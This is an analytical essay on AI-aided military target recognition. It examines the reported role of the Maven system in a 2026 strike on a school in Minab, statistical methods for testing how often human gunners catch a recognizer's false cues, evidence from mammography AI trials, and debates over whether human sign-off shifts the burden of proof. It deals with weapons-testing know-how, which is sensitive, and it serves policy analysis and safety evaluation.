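The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, US forces had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor (2026) that reviewers had an "exceedingly small" window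 to check that targets were legitimate. Neither Cooper nor Feldstein gave the number of reviewers or the minutes per target, so we cannot tell how thorough a typical check was.

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156, and Iranian state media had earlier reported 168.

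The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images that Amnesty International analyzed show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from December 1, 2025, three months before the attack, that shows people in front of the walled-off school. The school also had its own website. A reviewer could have checked the satellite images and the website, which were independent of the military's target records.

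What the software recommended is the central uncertainty. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and Central Command declined to comment on any role for AI while its investigation continued. The published accounts differ:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They say the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.
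- Klare reports a preliminary assessment by Central Command that intelligence maps failed to show the school's conversion to civilian use, and that the site joined an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.
- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify outdated target intelligence.

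These accounts are mostly compatible. An old record of a military base could have passed into Maven, and the software could have ranked it and matched it to a weapon as its designers intended. The recommendation would then have been wrong even though the software had made no recognition error. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed. If they are right, the recognition software did not misread the school, but people might still have caught the old mistake if the process had been slower.

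According to Albergotti's sources, people would have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, so they seem to have had more time than a Patriot crew. A reviewer who noticed an anomaly could have asked for computer vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones, which might well have revealed the new walls and the separate entrance. But the comparison would normally start only after someone became suspicious, and a reviewer who saw a current image beside an outdated record had little reason to be. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. That is plausible if someone had run the comparison on every target, but sources could not say whether anyone ran it on this one.

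An investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) puts the combined toll of the two strikes at 178 or more. The mission's finding does not establish what Maven displayed or what a reviewer did with it.

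The Pentagon presumably has records that would resolve much of this, including where the target entry came from, when someone last verified it, and how long the final reviewer had it open. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one checks the answer afterward. Without such checks, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The same records, collected for every strike and not only the disasters, would be the closest thing to a catch rate measured in war.

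## How can the operator and the recognizer be tested as one system?

There is no combat data on how often operators catch a recognizer's false cues, so a program that wants to count the operator as a safeguard has to measure that rate before the weapon enters service. If operators reject all 29 false cues in a test, testers can be 95 percent confident that operators accept no more than one in ten such cues. The hard part is finding false cues like those the recognizer will produce in combat, and showing them to operators without making the operators more suspicious than usual.

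### What the test has to reproduce

To measure how often gunners with thermal cameras catch the recognizer's false cues, testers could first run the recognizer on recordings from places its developers have never used, where survey teams know what every object is, and collect the objects it cues by mistake. They would then seat gunners at the display the army plans to field, show them these false cues mixed with correct ones, and count how many false cues the gunners fire at.

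Most testing shortcuts inflate the catch rate. Engineers who stand in for gunners do better because they built the recognizer and know its weaknesses better than a new gunner does, and a large office monitor shows details that a vehicle's display loses. The rate also rises when gunners have no distractions or when the test puts boxes around random objects.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already requires some of this. Operational testers, who judge whether a system works in realistic use, must evaluate the AI model, the human-machine team and the system as a whole. They must also have an independent test set that developers never see. It must include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Such a set would be a good source of hard false cues.

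Methods for measuring the team are less developed. The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) calls it critical to test human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. But the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Scores for the software alone are a poor substitute. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

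*Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, a paper by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues with US Army co-authors, describes two methods that could help. The first is to degrade test data to a chosen level of quality and measure how well the software performs. Testers could add the same fog or blur to the gunner's picture to see whether the gunner and the recognizer fail together. The second is a safety score that weights each kind of error by how serious it is. If testers calculated it from the gunner's shots instead of the recognizer's cues, the score would cover the gunner and the recognizer as a pair.

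### How many false cues are enough?

If operators really accepted 10 percent of false cues, the chance that they would reject 29 in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 percent, so 29 straight rejections are enough. If operators accept one false cue during the test, the test must include at least 46 false cues, and if they accept two, at least 61.

If a test allows no mistakes, good operators who accept only 5 percent of false cues, half the 10 percent limit, would pass it 23 percent of the time. A fairer test would use about 240 false cues and allow up to 16 acceptances. The same operators would then pass 90 percent of the time, and operators at the limit would still fail about 95 percent of the time.

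If the recognizer rarely gives false cues, operators must see many cues to encounter enough false ones. If one cue in 1,000 is false, they will see about 29,000 cues to encounter 29 false ones, and about 240,000 in the larger test. At ten seconds per cue, one gunner would need 81 hours to get through 29,000. In a simulator, a hundred gunners could share them and finish in under an hour each. A live-range test would probably cost too much, because every correct cue needs a real or dummy tank.

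Sharing the work among gunners also gives better evidence, because 29 rejections by one person show mainly that this person is careful. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of false cues per gunner and ρ is the correlation between one gunner's results. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Ten gunners who each see 24 false cues provide about as much information as 73 independent observations, while sixty gunners who each see four provide about 185.

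Gunners can also pass the overall test while being poor at rejecting look-alikes, such as tractors with raised loaders. If only six of the 29 false cues are look-alikes, gunners who accept 30 percent of look-alikes would still reject all six about 12 percent of the time. A program that expects many look-alikes therefore needs at least 29 of them in the test. Separate results for day and night, and for rested and busy crews, would require 29 for each of the four combinations, or 116 in all.

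### Planting false cues

Testers can save time by planting false cues, which means including more of them than the recognizer would normally produce. The trouble is that people adjust their judgment to how often the cues are right. The table shows what this would do to an ideal gunner with a good view (d′ = 2) who considers a wrong engagement ten times as bad as rejecting a real tank:

| False cues in the test | Cues needed to include 29 false ones | Time for one gunner | Ideal gunner's catch rate |
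|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (natural rate) | 29,000 | 81 hours | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 2,900 | 8 hours | 44% |
| 1 in 20 | 580 | 1.6 hours | 75% |
| 1 in 2 | 58 | 10 minutes | 98% |

In the ten-minute test, this ideal gunner would catch 98 percent of false cues, but in service the same gunner would catch only 10 percent. Real gunners adjust less than the ideal one, so the true gap should be smaller. Even so, the error makes the system look safer than it is, and it is largest in the shortest test.

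Testers can check whether gunners miss more false cues when such cues are rare by planting them at several rates. If gunners catch 95 percent of false cues when half of all cues are false, and 85 percent when one in 20 is false, the catch rate in service is probably lower still. Testers can also hide a few false cues in months of routine simulator training, so that gunners never know when they are being tested. Planting cues on a loaded weapon would be reckless, because a gunner who failed the test would fire at a civilian.

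### Retesting after a software update

A new version of the recognizer makes different mistakes, and operators may be worse at catching them. One example is Transpara, a commercial program that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, which radiologists had read without the software.

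The new version was better overall. It gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, though 11 of these cancers lost their top score. But it did no better on the 200 interval cancers, which came to light in the two years after a screening that had missed them. Of these, 23 gained a top score and 24 lost one. The improvement was thus almost entirely in cancers that people had found without help. (Some interval cancers were probably invisible at screening, so no version could have found them.)

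The new version also shared more of the radiologists' false alarms. Among women whom radiologists had recalled for further tests but who did not have cancer, the share with a top score rose from 25.2 to 31.4 percent. Among all examinations, that share rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. A similar update to a military recognizer could lead it to box more of the tractors that gunners also mistake for tanks. Larsen and colleagues did not test how radiologists respond to the new scores, so they could not say whether the catch rate would fall.

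A program could test a software update by running the old and new versions on the same stored recordings. The comparison would show which false cues have disappeared and which are new. Gunners could then judge the cues the new version produces, which takes them only a few hours. The program would need to add recordings regularly, because developers will gradually tune the software to any set they know well.

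Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, recommend that the Navy's weapons safety organization reexamine every update to a recognizer's training data. They concede that the organization could not keep up if learned software became common. In the meantime, they advise against sending such updates to ships and aircraft on operations. In one of their examples, a ship with a poor connection downloads a corrupted file, and the crew loads it into a weapon without knowing it is corrupted.

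### Building the safety argument

A catch rate is useful only if testers know which mistakes the operator is supposed to catch. Interdependence analysis, a method from robotics, can help identify them. Analysts divide a mission into tasks and list the abilities each task requires. They rate each team member, human or machine, on those abilities by color: green for able, yellow for imperfectly reliable, orange for some ability but not enough, and red for none. Finally, they ask whether the person can observe what the software is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it to do something else.

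For a gunner with one thermal image, part of the table might look like this (the ratings are invented):

| Ability needed | Recognizer | Gunner |
|---|---|---|
| Find vehicle-sized objects quickly | Green | Yellow |
| Tell a tank from a tractor at long range | Yellow | Orange |
| Tell an enemy tank from a friendly one | Red | Orange |
| Hold fire | Red | Green |

The gunner can always hold fire but often can't tell when to do so. Live video from a drone might change the orange ratings to yellow. Nagy and Miller likewise call a user's final approval "meaningless" if the user can't tell how well the algorithm is performing in real conditions. They want the Navy to consider requiring this analysis before it certifies a weapon.

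The analysis exposes gaps but does not measure anything. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colors are subjective, and they address the risk of human error mainly by citing the Navy's careful training. To justify skipping the code review when people can intervene, they would need to measure how often people catch errors instead of relying on the color.

Claims-based assurance gives such measurements a place in the argument. Kapusta and colleagues propose that a program start from one overall claim, that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk, and divide it into smaller claims. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a claim is true. For the gunner, the smaller claims might be:

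- The recognizer falsely cues no more than 1 in 1,000 non-targets.
- Gunners accept no more than 10 percent of those false cues.
- Both figures hold for the current software, in the places where the army will use it, with a busy crew.
- Someone will notice if either figure gets worse.

Together, the two figures give the limit used in earlier examples, one wrong engagement per 10,000 non-targets. If testers establish each figure with 95 percent confidence, their confidence that both are true could be as low as 90 percent, so a program that needs 95 percent confidence overall must test each part more.

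Unlike the safety standard's matrix, the format makes missing evidence easy to see. But Kapusta and colleagues leave the methods and the acceptable level of risk to each program. A developer could claim that "a trained operator confirms every target" and offer a training certificate as evidence, so a reviewer would have to insist on a catch rate.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g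 = −0.27), as a gunner does.

The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers, for example, used the same experimental design for two tasks with equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
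|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, a skilled gunner should improve a mediocre recognizer's results the most and might make an excellent recognizer's results worse.

However, we can't tell from these averages whether a human check reduces wrong engagements. Most of the experiments measured overall performance, but a weapons program may accept missing some real targets to avoid killing a civilian. An operator who rejects some false cues and many real tanks could lower the pair's overall accuracy and still reduce wrong engagements.

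The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the evidence for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers, with 1,955 measured effects, as of October 26, 2026. As before, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did relatively better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers' checks of the agents' work were small, and generative AI is a different technology from a target recognizer, but the agreement between two almost separate sets of studies is impressive.

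Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a test of the AI alone. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the person helped. A weapons program should therefore test gunners alone, the recognizer alone, and both together on the same scenes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, likewise recommends measuring clinicians directly with and without AI, because an accurate model does not guarantee accurate users.

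### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial shows that a large organization can test people and software as one system and get good results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other, Transpara version 1.7 scored each examination, then two radiologists read those with the top score of 10 and one radiologist read the rest.

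*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports a trial in which radiologists always saw the software's risk score. They first read the images without the software's marks, then with them if there were any. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. The researchers had decided in advance that they could stop the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. After 80,000 women had been screened, it had found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for standard reading.

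Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that, in the full trial, radiologists with AI found 338 cancers and those without it found 262. The false-alarm rate was almost the same in both groups, and there were 44 percent fewer readings with AI.

The trial's last results, published in January 2026, covered interval cancers, the ones that screening had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and it did. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly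 cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun using the method.

The trial does not contradict the meta-analyses, because it did not test the software alone. It tested the arrangement that hospitals would use, with radiologists doing their normal work at the normal rate of cancer. The division of labor probably mattered too, since the software directed the second radiologist's time to the riskiest images. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out.

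The trial also provides a rough catch rate. At the interim analysis, the software had flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk, and 136 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists turned down 301 of the other 354, or 85 percent, although they had been told to recall these women unless the flag was obviously false. Some of the 301 may have had an undetected cancer, but taken at face value, the radiologists accepted 15 percent of false flags and would have failed a test with a 10 percent limit. They had good reason to be lenient, since a needless recall does far less harm than a missed cancer, whereas a gunner has more reason to be strict but much less time to decide.

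### What carries over to targeting

An army could copy much of the trial's design in exercises and simulators. It could assign crews at random to work with or without the recognizer, use the intended display and procedures, and set the stopping limit before anyone sees the results.

Finding out which decisions were right is harder. The Swedish researchers could use biopsies, a cancer registry and two years of follow-up. On a test range, the testers know what every vehicle is because they put it there, but in combat, a burned-out truck may be behind enemy lines, where investigators can't reach it. Investigating every strike would still not give a catch rate, because strikes reveal only the false cues that operators accepted. An army would also have to investigate a sample of the objects that its operators chose not to attack.

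Unlike tumors, enemies also try to deceive. Random sampling can show how often gunners accept the false cues that occur in a given area, but it cannot put an upper limit on how often they would accept decoys designed to fool both them and the software. Kapusta and colleagues call for rigorous attempts to fool the AI during testing. For an aided system, the testers who play the enemy should also try to fool the gunner, and they should report how often they succeeded and what resources they needed.

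A gunner under fire would also rarely have as long as a radiologist, who Lång and colleagues assume reads 50 examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, argue that the right amount of automation depends on how much time is available, and that a very fast attack may require a more automatic defense. A catch rate measured in the slower mode would then not be evidence about the faster one, so the program would need separate evidence for each.

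### Monitoring and withdrawing the reduced burden

Good test results can go out of date quickly. Version 2.1 of Transpara was in clinical use from December 2024, more than a year before the last MASAI results for version 1.7 appeared. Results can also change with conditions, even if the software stays the same. A study of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms went well. When the same researchers then connected the AI to 12 British screening sites, the live images differed enough from earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

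The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing requires testing to continue after a system enters service. Kapusta and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the data, collecting reports from operators, and reassessing the system at regular intervals and after major changes. For an aided weapon, a fall in the catch rate should count as a change in the system, even if nobody has changed the software. The program should also measure the catch rate again when crews move to a new region, get a new display or face new decoys.

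Suppose a unit's gunners meet 61 hard false cues in simulator training every three months, scattered among many correct ones. The program could use these rules:

| False cues accepted, out of 61 | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The evidence still supports a limit of 10 percent, and the reduced burden continues |
| 3 to 10 | The result is unclear, and the program runs a larger test |
| 11 or more | The program withdraws the reduced burden |

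If gunners were exactly at the 10 percent limit, they would accept 11 or more only about 4 percent of the time, so mistaken withdrawals would be rare. If their acceptance rate had slipped to 20 percent, the check would trigger a withdrawal about 70 percent of the time, and most of the remaining cases would lead to a larger test. Without the middle row, a program that acted only on proof of a decline would miss about 30 percent of such declines at each check.

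The weapon can stay in service even if the reduced burden is withdrawn. If the catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, the recognizer needs 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. Until testers complete them, commanders could require a second source, such as drone video, before each shot, or use the recognizer only where there are few civilian vehicles. The program should agree on these steps before fielding the weapon, because a unit that depends on its recognizer in a war will be reluctant to accept new restrictions.

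## Does the operator's decision remove the burden or pass it on?

The operator's decision removes part of the burden and passes on the rest. An operator who rejects false cues prevents wrong engagements, which justifies proving less about the recognizer. But someone then has to train that operator, design a usable display, allow enough time for each decision and measure the results. US rules reduce the proof required for the software without ensuring that anyone does this other work, and the operator often gets the blame when no one does it.

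### The argument that the burden only moves

Critics of human oversight rules come from law, sociology and international relations, and most of them write about more than weapons. Applied to aided target recognition, their argument has four steps:

1. Rules ask for less proof about software when a person makes the final decision.
2. That is reasonable only if the person catches enough of the software's mistakes.
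3. The rules rarely require anyone to show that the person does.
4. An unproved claim about people therefore replaces an unproved claim about software.

This fits US weapons policy, which exempts a weapon from the senior reviews if a gunner selects the target, even if the gunner's view is poor. It fits the safety standard less well, because the standard directs programs to validate every safety measure and probably gives no credit for a gunner who has only one thermal image.

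Medical software offers a close parallel. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how a US law, the 21st Century Cures Act, lets developers avoid the Food and Drug Administration's costly approval process if their software only advises a health professional. When Duke University built Sepsis Watch, which warns doctors of a life-threatening reaction to infection, its team worked closely with regulators to make sure it qualified. The exemption depends on whether the developer intends the professional to review the advice independently, not on how often doctors actually do so.

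Crootof and her co-authors call it regulatory arbitrage when a developer keeps a person in the loop to avoid stricter rules. The medical exemption at least requires that the professional be able to review the basis for each recommendation. Directive 3000.09 does not require this for individual cues, and a box labeled "tank" does not show the gunner why the software chose that label.

### How well people oversee software elsewhere

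*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, most of them about software that advises officials such as judges and social workers. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others require that officials be free to override the software, or call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the official can override the software, understands it and considers other information.

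Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and their overrides mostly made outcomes worse. Explanations of the software's output sometimes led people to trust it more even when it was wrong.

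Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot check by looking at the defendant. A gunner judges a present fact, such as whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor. A sharp image may settle the question, but a blurry one leaves the gunner in much the same position as the judge. Facial recognition is a closer comparison, and the police did badly at it. However, Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

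Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed software seem acceptable. He argues that if officials do not trust an algorithm to work without frequent corrections, they should improve it or stop using it. He points out that agencies can praise an algorithm for outperforming people and then cite human review when someone questions its accuracy. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when the public became concerned.

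General Murray likewise described the ATLAS gun sight as better than many gunners at identifying threats, yet the gunner was supposed to check it. The two can be consistent, because people can be no better than the software at finding tanks but still much better at rejecting rocks, as they were in the Army's older tests.

### Who gets the blame

Even an effective check can leave operators with more responsibility than control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

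Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored recurring problems with a clogged filter, and designers had built a control room where operators could not see what was happening.

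Crootof and colleagues give a military example. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. A notice showed which station was steering the ship, but the type was so small that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

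Gunners could be blamed for a recognizer's errors even if the program meets its safety target. Suppose that the recognizer falsely cues 1 in 1,000 non-targets and that gunners reject 90 percent of the false cues. If the recognizers examine a million non-targets during a war, they will produce 1,000 false cues, and gunners will accept 100 of them. The program's safety target allowed for roughly that many wrong engagements. But investigators looking into any one of them would find a gunner who mistook a tractor for a tank, and they might not examine the recognizer's part in the error.

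That would be unfair to the gunner, but it would not show that the check had failed, because the other 900 false cues led to no attack. The harm to safety comes later, because an army that attributes each accident to an individual may never discover that the display was too coarse, and a developer who expects the operator to take the blame has less reason to improve it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly warns that adding a human should not be a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

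### How practice lowers expectations

Critics also worry that armed forces gradually get used to weaker human control. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied 28 air defense systems and found that automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. Operators may have little to do for long periods and then only seconds to make a decision that depends on understanding a complex machine. Bode and Watts say such operators are unintentionally "set up to fail".

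They list three conditions for real control. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinize the system's choice. The operator should also be able to stop the attack. A gunner with one blurry thermal image can hold fire, and might meet the first condition after good training, but has little to check the system's label against.

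*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) explains how the accepted standard of human oversight can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. International declarations call for human oversight or judgment but do not say how much is enough, so whatever armed forces already do comes to seem appropriate. For example, if one army fields a gun sight that gives the operator ten seconds to judge each target, the developers of the next sight can treat ten seconds as normal and aim for eight.

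Loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving onto a target, show how uncertain the operator's role can be. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours, so the scene can change a great deal between launch and attack. Many manufacturers say that a person supervises the weapon but also hint that it could attack without one. The Turkish company STM once advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" for its Kargu-2. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 to attack autonomously, STM said that an operator fully performed the drone's missions.

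The evidence that operators' control has eroded is incomplete, because Bode and Watts based their detailed analysis of air defense on failures: two friendly-fire incidents and the shooting down of three airliners. Such cases can show how operators lose control, but not how often they prevent mistakes. Navies automated these defenses because people were too slow to stop low-flying missiles, so keeping the older form of control might have led to more sailors' deaths.

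### What people add

People often know things that a sensor cannot detect. Crootof and her co-authors describe software that assumes a blood transfusion is available when it calculates the risk of a medical treatment. A doctor who knows that the patient refuses transfusions can correct for this. A gunner might likewise know that a ceasefire began an hour ago, or that farmers are bringing in the harvest, neither of which a thermal image would show.

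A gunner can also hold fire when in doubt, although this helps much less in air defense, where waiting can kill the crew.

Operators can also limit how far an error spreads. Suppose a faulty update makes the recognizer label a common tractor as a tank, and 200 armored vehicles each encounter one. Automatic weapons would attack all 200 tractors. If gunners caught only 30 percent of the errors and every crew acted alone, they would still attack 140. But the other 60 crews would know something was wrong, and an early report from one of them could lead commanders to withdraw the update before most of the attacks took place.

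Human review can greatly reduce errors and still leave many of them. In Michigan, an automated system called MIDAS accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong when no person reviewed them and 44 percent were wrong when someone did.

The two groups of cases may have differed, but suppose they began with the same mix, so that 7 of every 100 accusations were right and 93 were wrong. If reviewers kept all 7 correct accusations, they must have let through about 5.5 wrong ones to end up with 44 percent wrong. They would have rejected 94 percent of the false accusations, which is an excellent rate, but nearly half of the accusations they kept would still have been false because the software made so many false ones.

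Crootof and her co-authors do not oppose putting people in the loop. Their complaint is that policymakers rarely specify what the people are for. They identify nine possible roles, several of which could apply to a gunner. Each would need different evidence:

| Purpose of the gunner's decision | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Correct the recognizer's mistakes | The catch rate for realistic false cues |
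| Step in when the system malfunctions | Performance in drills with sudden failures |
| Slow down the attack | The time between a cue and a shot |
| Take responsibility | Enough authority, information and time to refuse |
| Respect the dignity of the person under attack | A moral argument, since no test can settle it |
| Reassure the public | Public opinion, which reveals nothing about safety |

Only the first two roles could justify doing less to prove that the recognizer is accurate. A slower attack might help the gunner catch errors, but the program would still have to measure whether it did.

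### The legal duty to verify targets

Defenders of the human role can also appeal to the law of war. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

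The duty falls on people, who must still meet it when software labels a target on their screen. A gunner who chooses a target is deciding on an attack, and the commander who sent the gunner and the staff who planned the mission have their own duties. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to those with the authority and practical possibility to do so. On that reading, a commander cannot pass this duty to a gunner who has no real chance to stop the attack.

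The law is a strong reason to keep a person involved, but it does not establish that the person's check works. The law may also require more than a quick look. If a drone overhead could show whether a vehicle is a tractor, and there is time to ask for its video, asking is probably feasible. A program that leaves that video off the gunner's display has limited what the gunner can feasibly verify.

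Legal responsibility is also less likely to lead to punishment than people might expect. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so a gunner who accepts a false cue in good faith will probably not be convicted, though an inquiry could still end the gunner's career. The state and its commanders are responsible for the choice of recognizer, display and training, and that responsibility is harder to assign to any one person.

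In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, called for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration and area, along with effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time. These proposals cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a weapon whose gunner approves each target would usually fall outside them. Approval that is only a formality could therefore weaken the ICRC's proposed rules, as it can weaken the Pentagon's.

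### Human judgment before the weapon is used

Some of the Pentagon's defenders do not rely on an operator's check. Michael Horowitz, who led the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials should stop talking about a human "in the loop", because the phrase suggests continuous supervision that even many ordinary guided weapons lack. He says the US government has opposed the term "meaningful human control" for the same reason. In his view, the important requirement is that a person makes an informed decision before the use of force and remains accountable for it.

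Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its target where radio links do not work. A commander authorizes the use of force and someone launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterward. People have judged that an attack is appropriate there, but the software determines whether the missile picks out a bomber or an airliner. Horowitz relies on the Pentagon's testing for that part. He also expects autonomy to be much harder to prove for a tank than for weapons used in less cluttered places, because a tank meets a greater variety of targets and surroundings.

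This is a coherent defense of human responsibility, but it is no reason to test the recognizer less, because the person decides before the software has produced any output for them to check.

### What the two sides dispute

The critics and defenders agree that recognizers make mistakes, that people sometimes defer to them, and that humans must answer for attacks. Green does not want governments to remove people and let algorithms decide. Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary but warn that it cannot solve the whole problem.

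Part of the disagreement is factual. There are no combat data on how often operators catch the software's errors, so critics cite evidence from courts and air defense, while defenders point to military training and to experiments such as the one with West Point cadets. Testing gunners with the actual recognizer could narrow this disagreement considerably.

Such tests would not settle who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. An army could not publish its recognizer's weaknesses without helping the enemy. It could submit the same evidence to officials outside the program. The Pentagon's senior reviews come closest to this, but they exempt weapons whose operators select the target. A commander might reply that delay also leads to deaths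 if soldiers have to fight without the system. Deciding which risk to accept first depends on values as well as evidence.

The two sides may also disagree about whether a human decision has value when it does not reduce errors. Someone who cares only about avoiding wrong engagements should prefer an automatic weapon if it makes fewer of them, but someone who believes that leaving a killing to a machine violates human dignity would still want a person to decide.

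### Who takes on the work

The AutoPractices Project, a European research effort led by Bode, consulted 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields about how to strengthen the human role. Its *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) describes nine stages in the life of a military AI system, from before development to reuse or retirement, and people make choices at every stage. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand a system and foresee its effects, decide in time, and act in a way that makes a difference.

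Most of what a gunner needs for this has to come from other people:

| Who | Work that the gunner's check creates | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers | Provide practice with realistic false cues, and repeat it after software updates | Gunners may meet their first convincing false cue in combat |
| Interface designers | Show enough detail, and other sources, to tell a tank from a tractor | Gunners can refuse to fire but do not know when they should |
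| Testers | Measure how many false cues gunners accept | The program relies on a guess |
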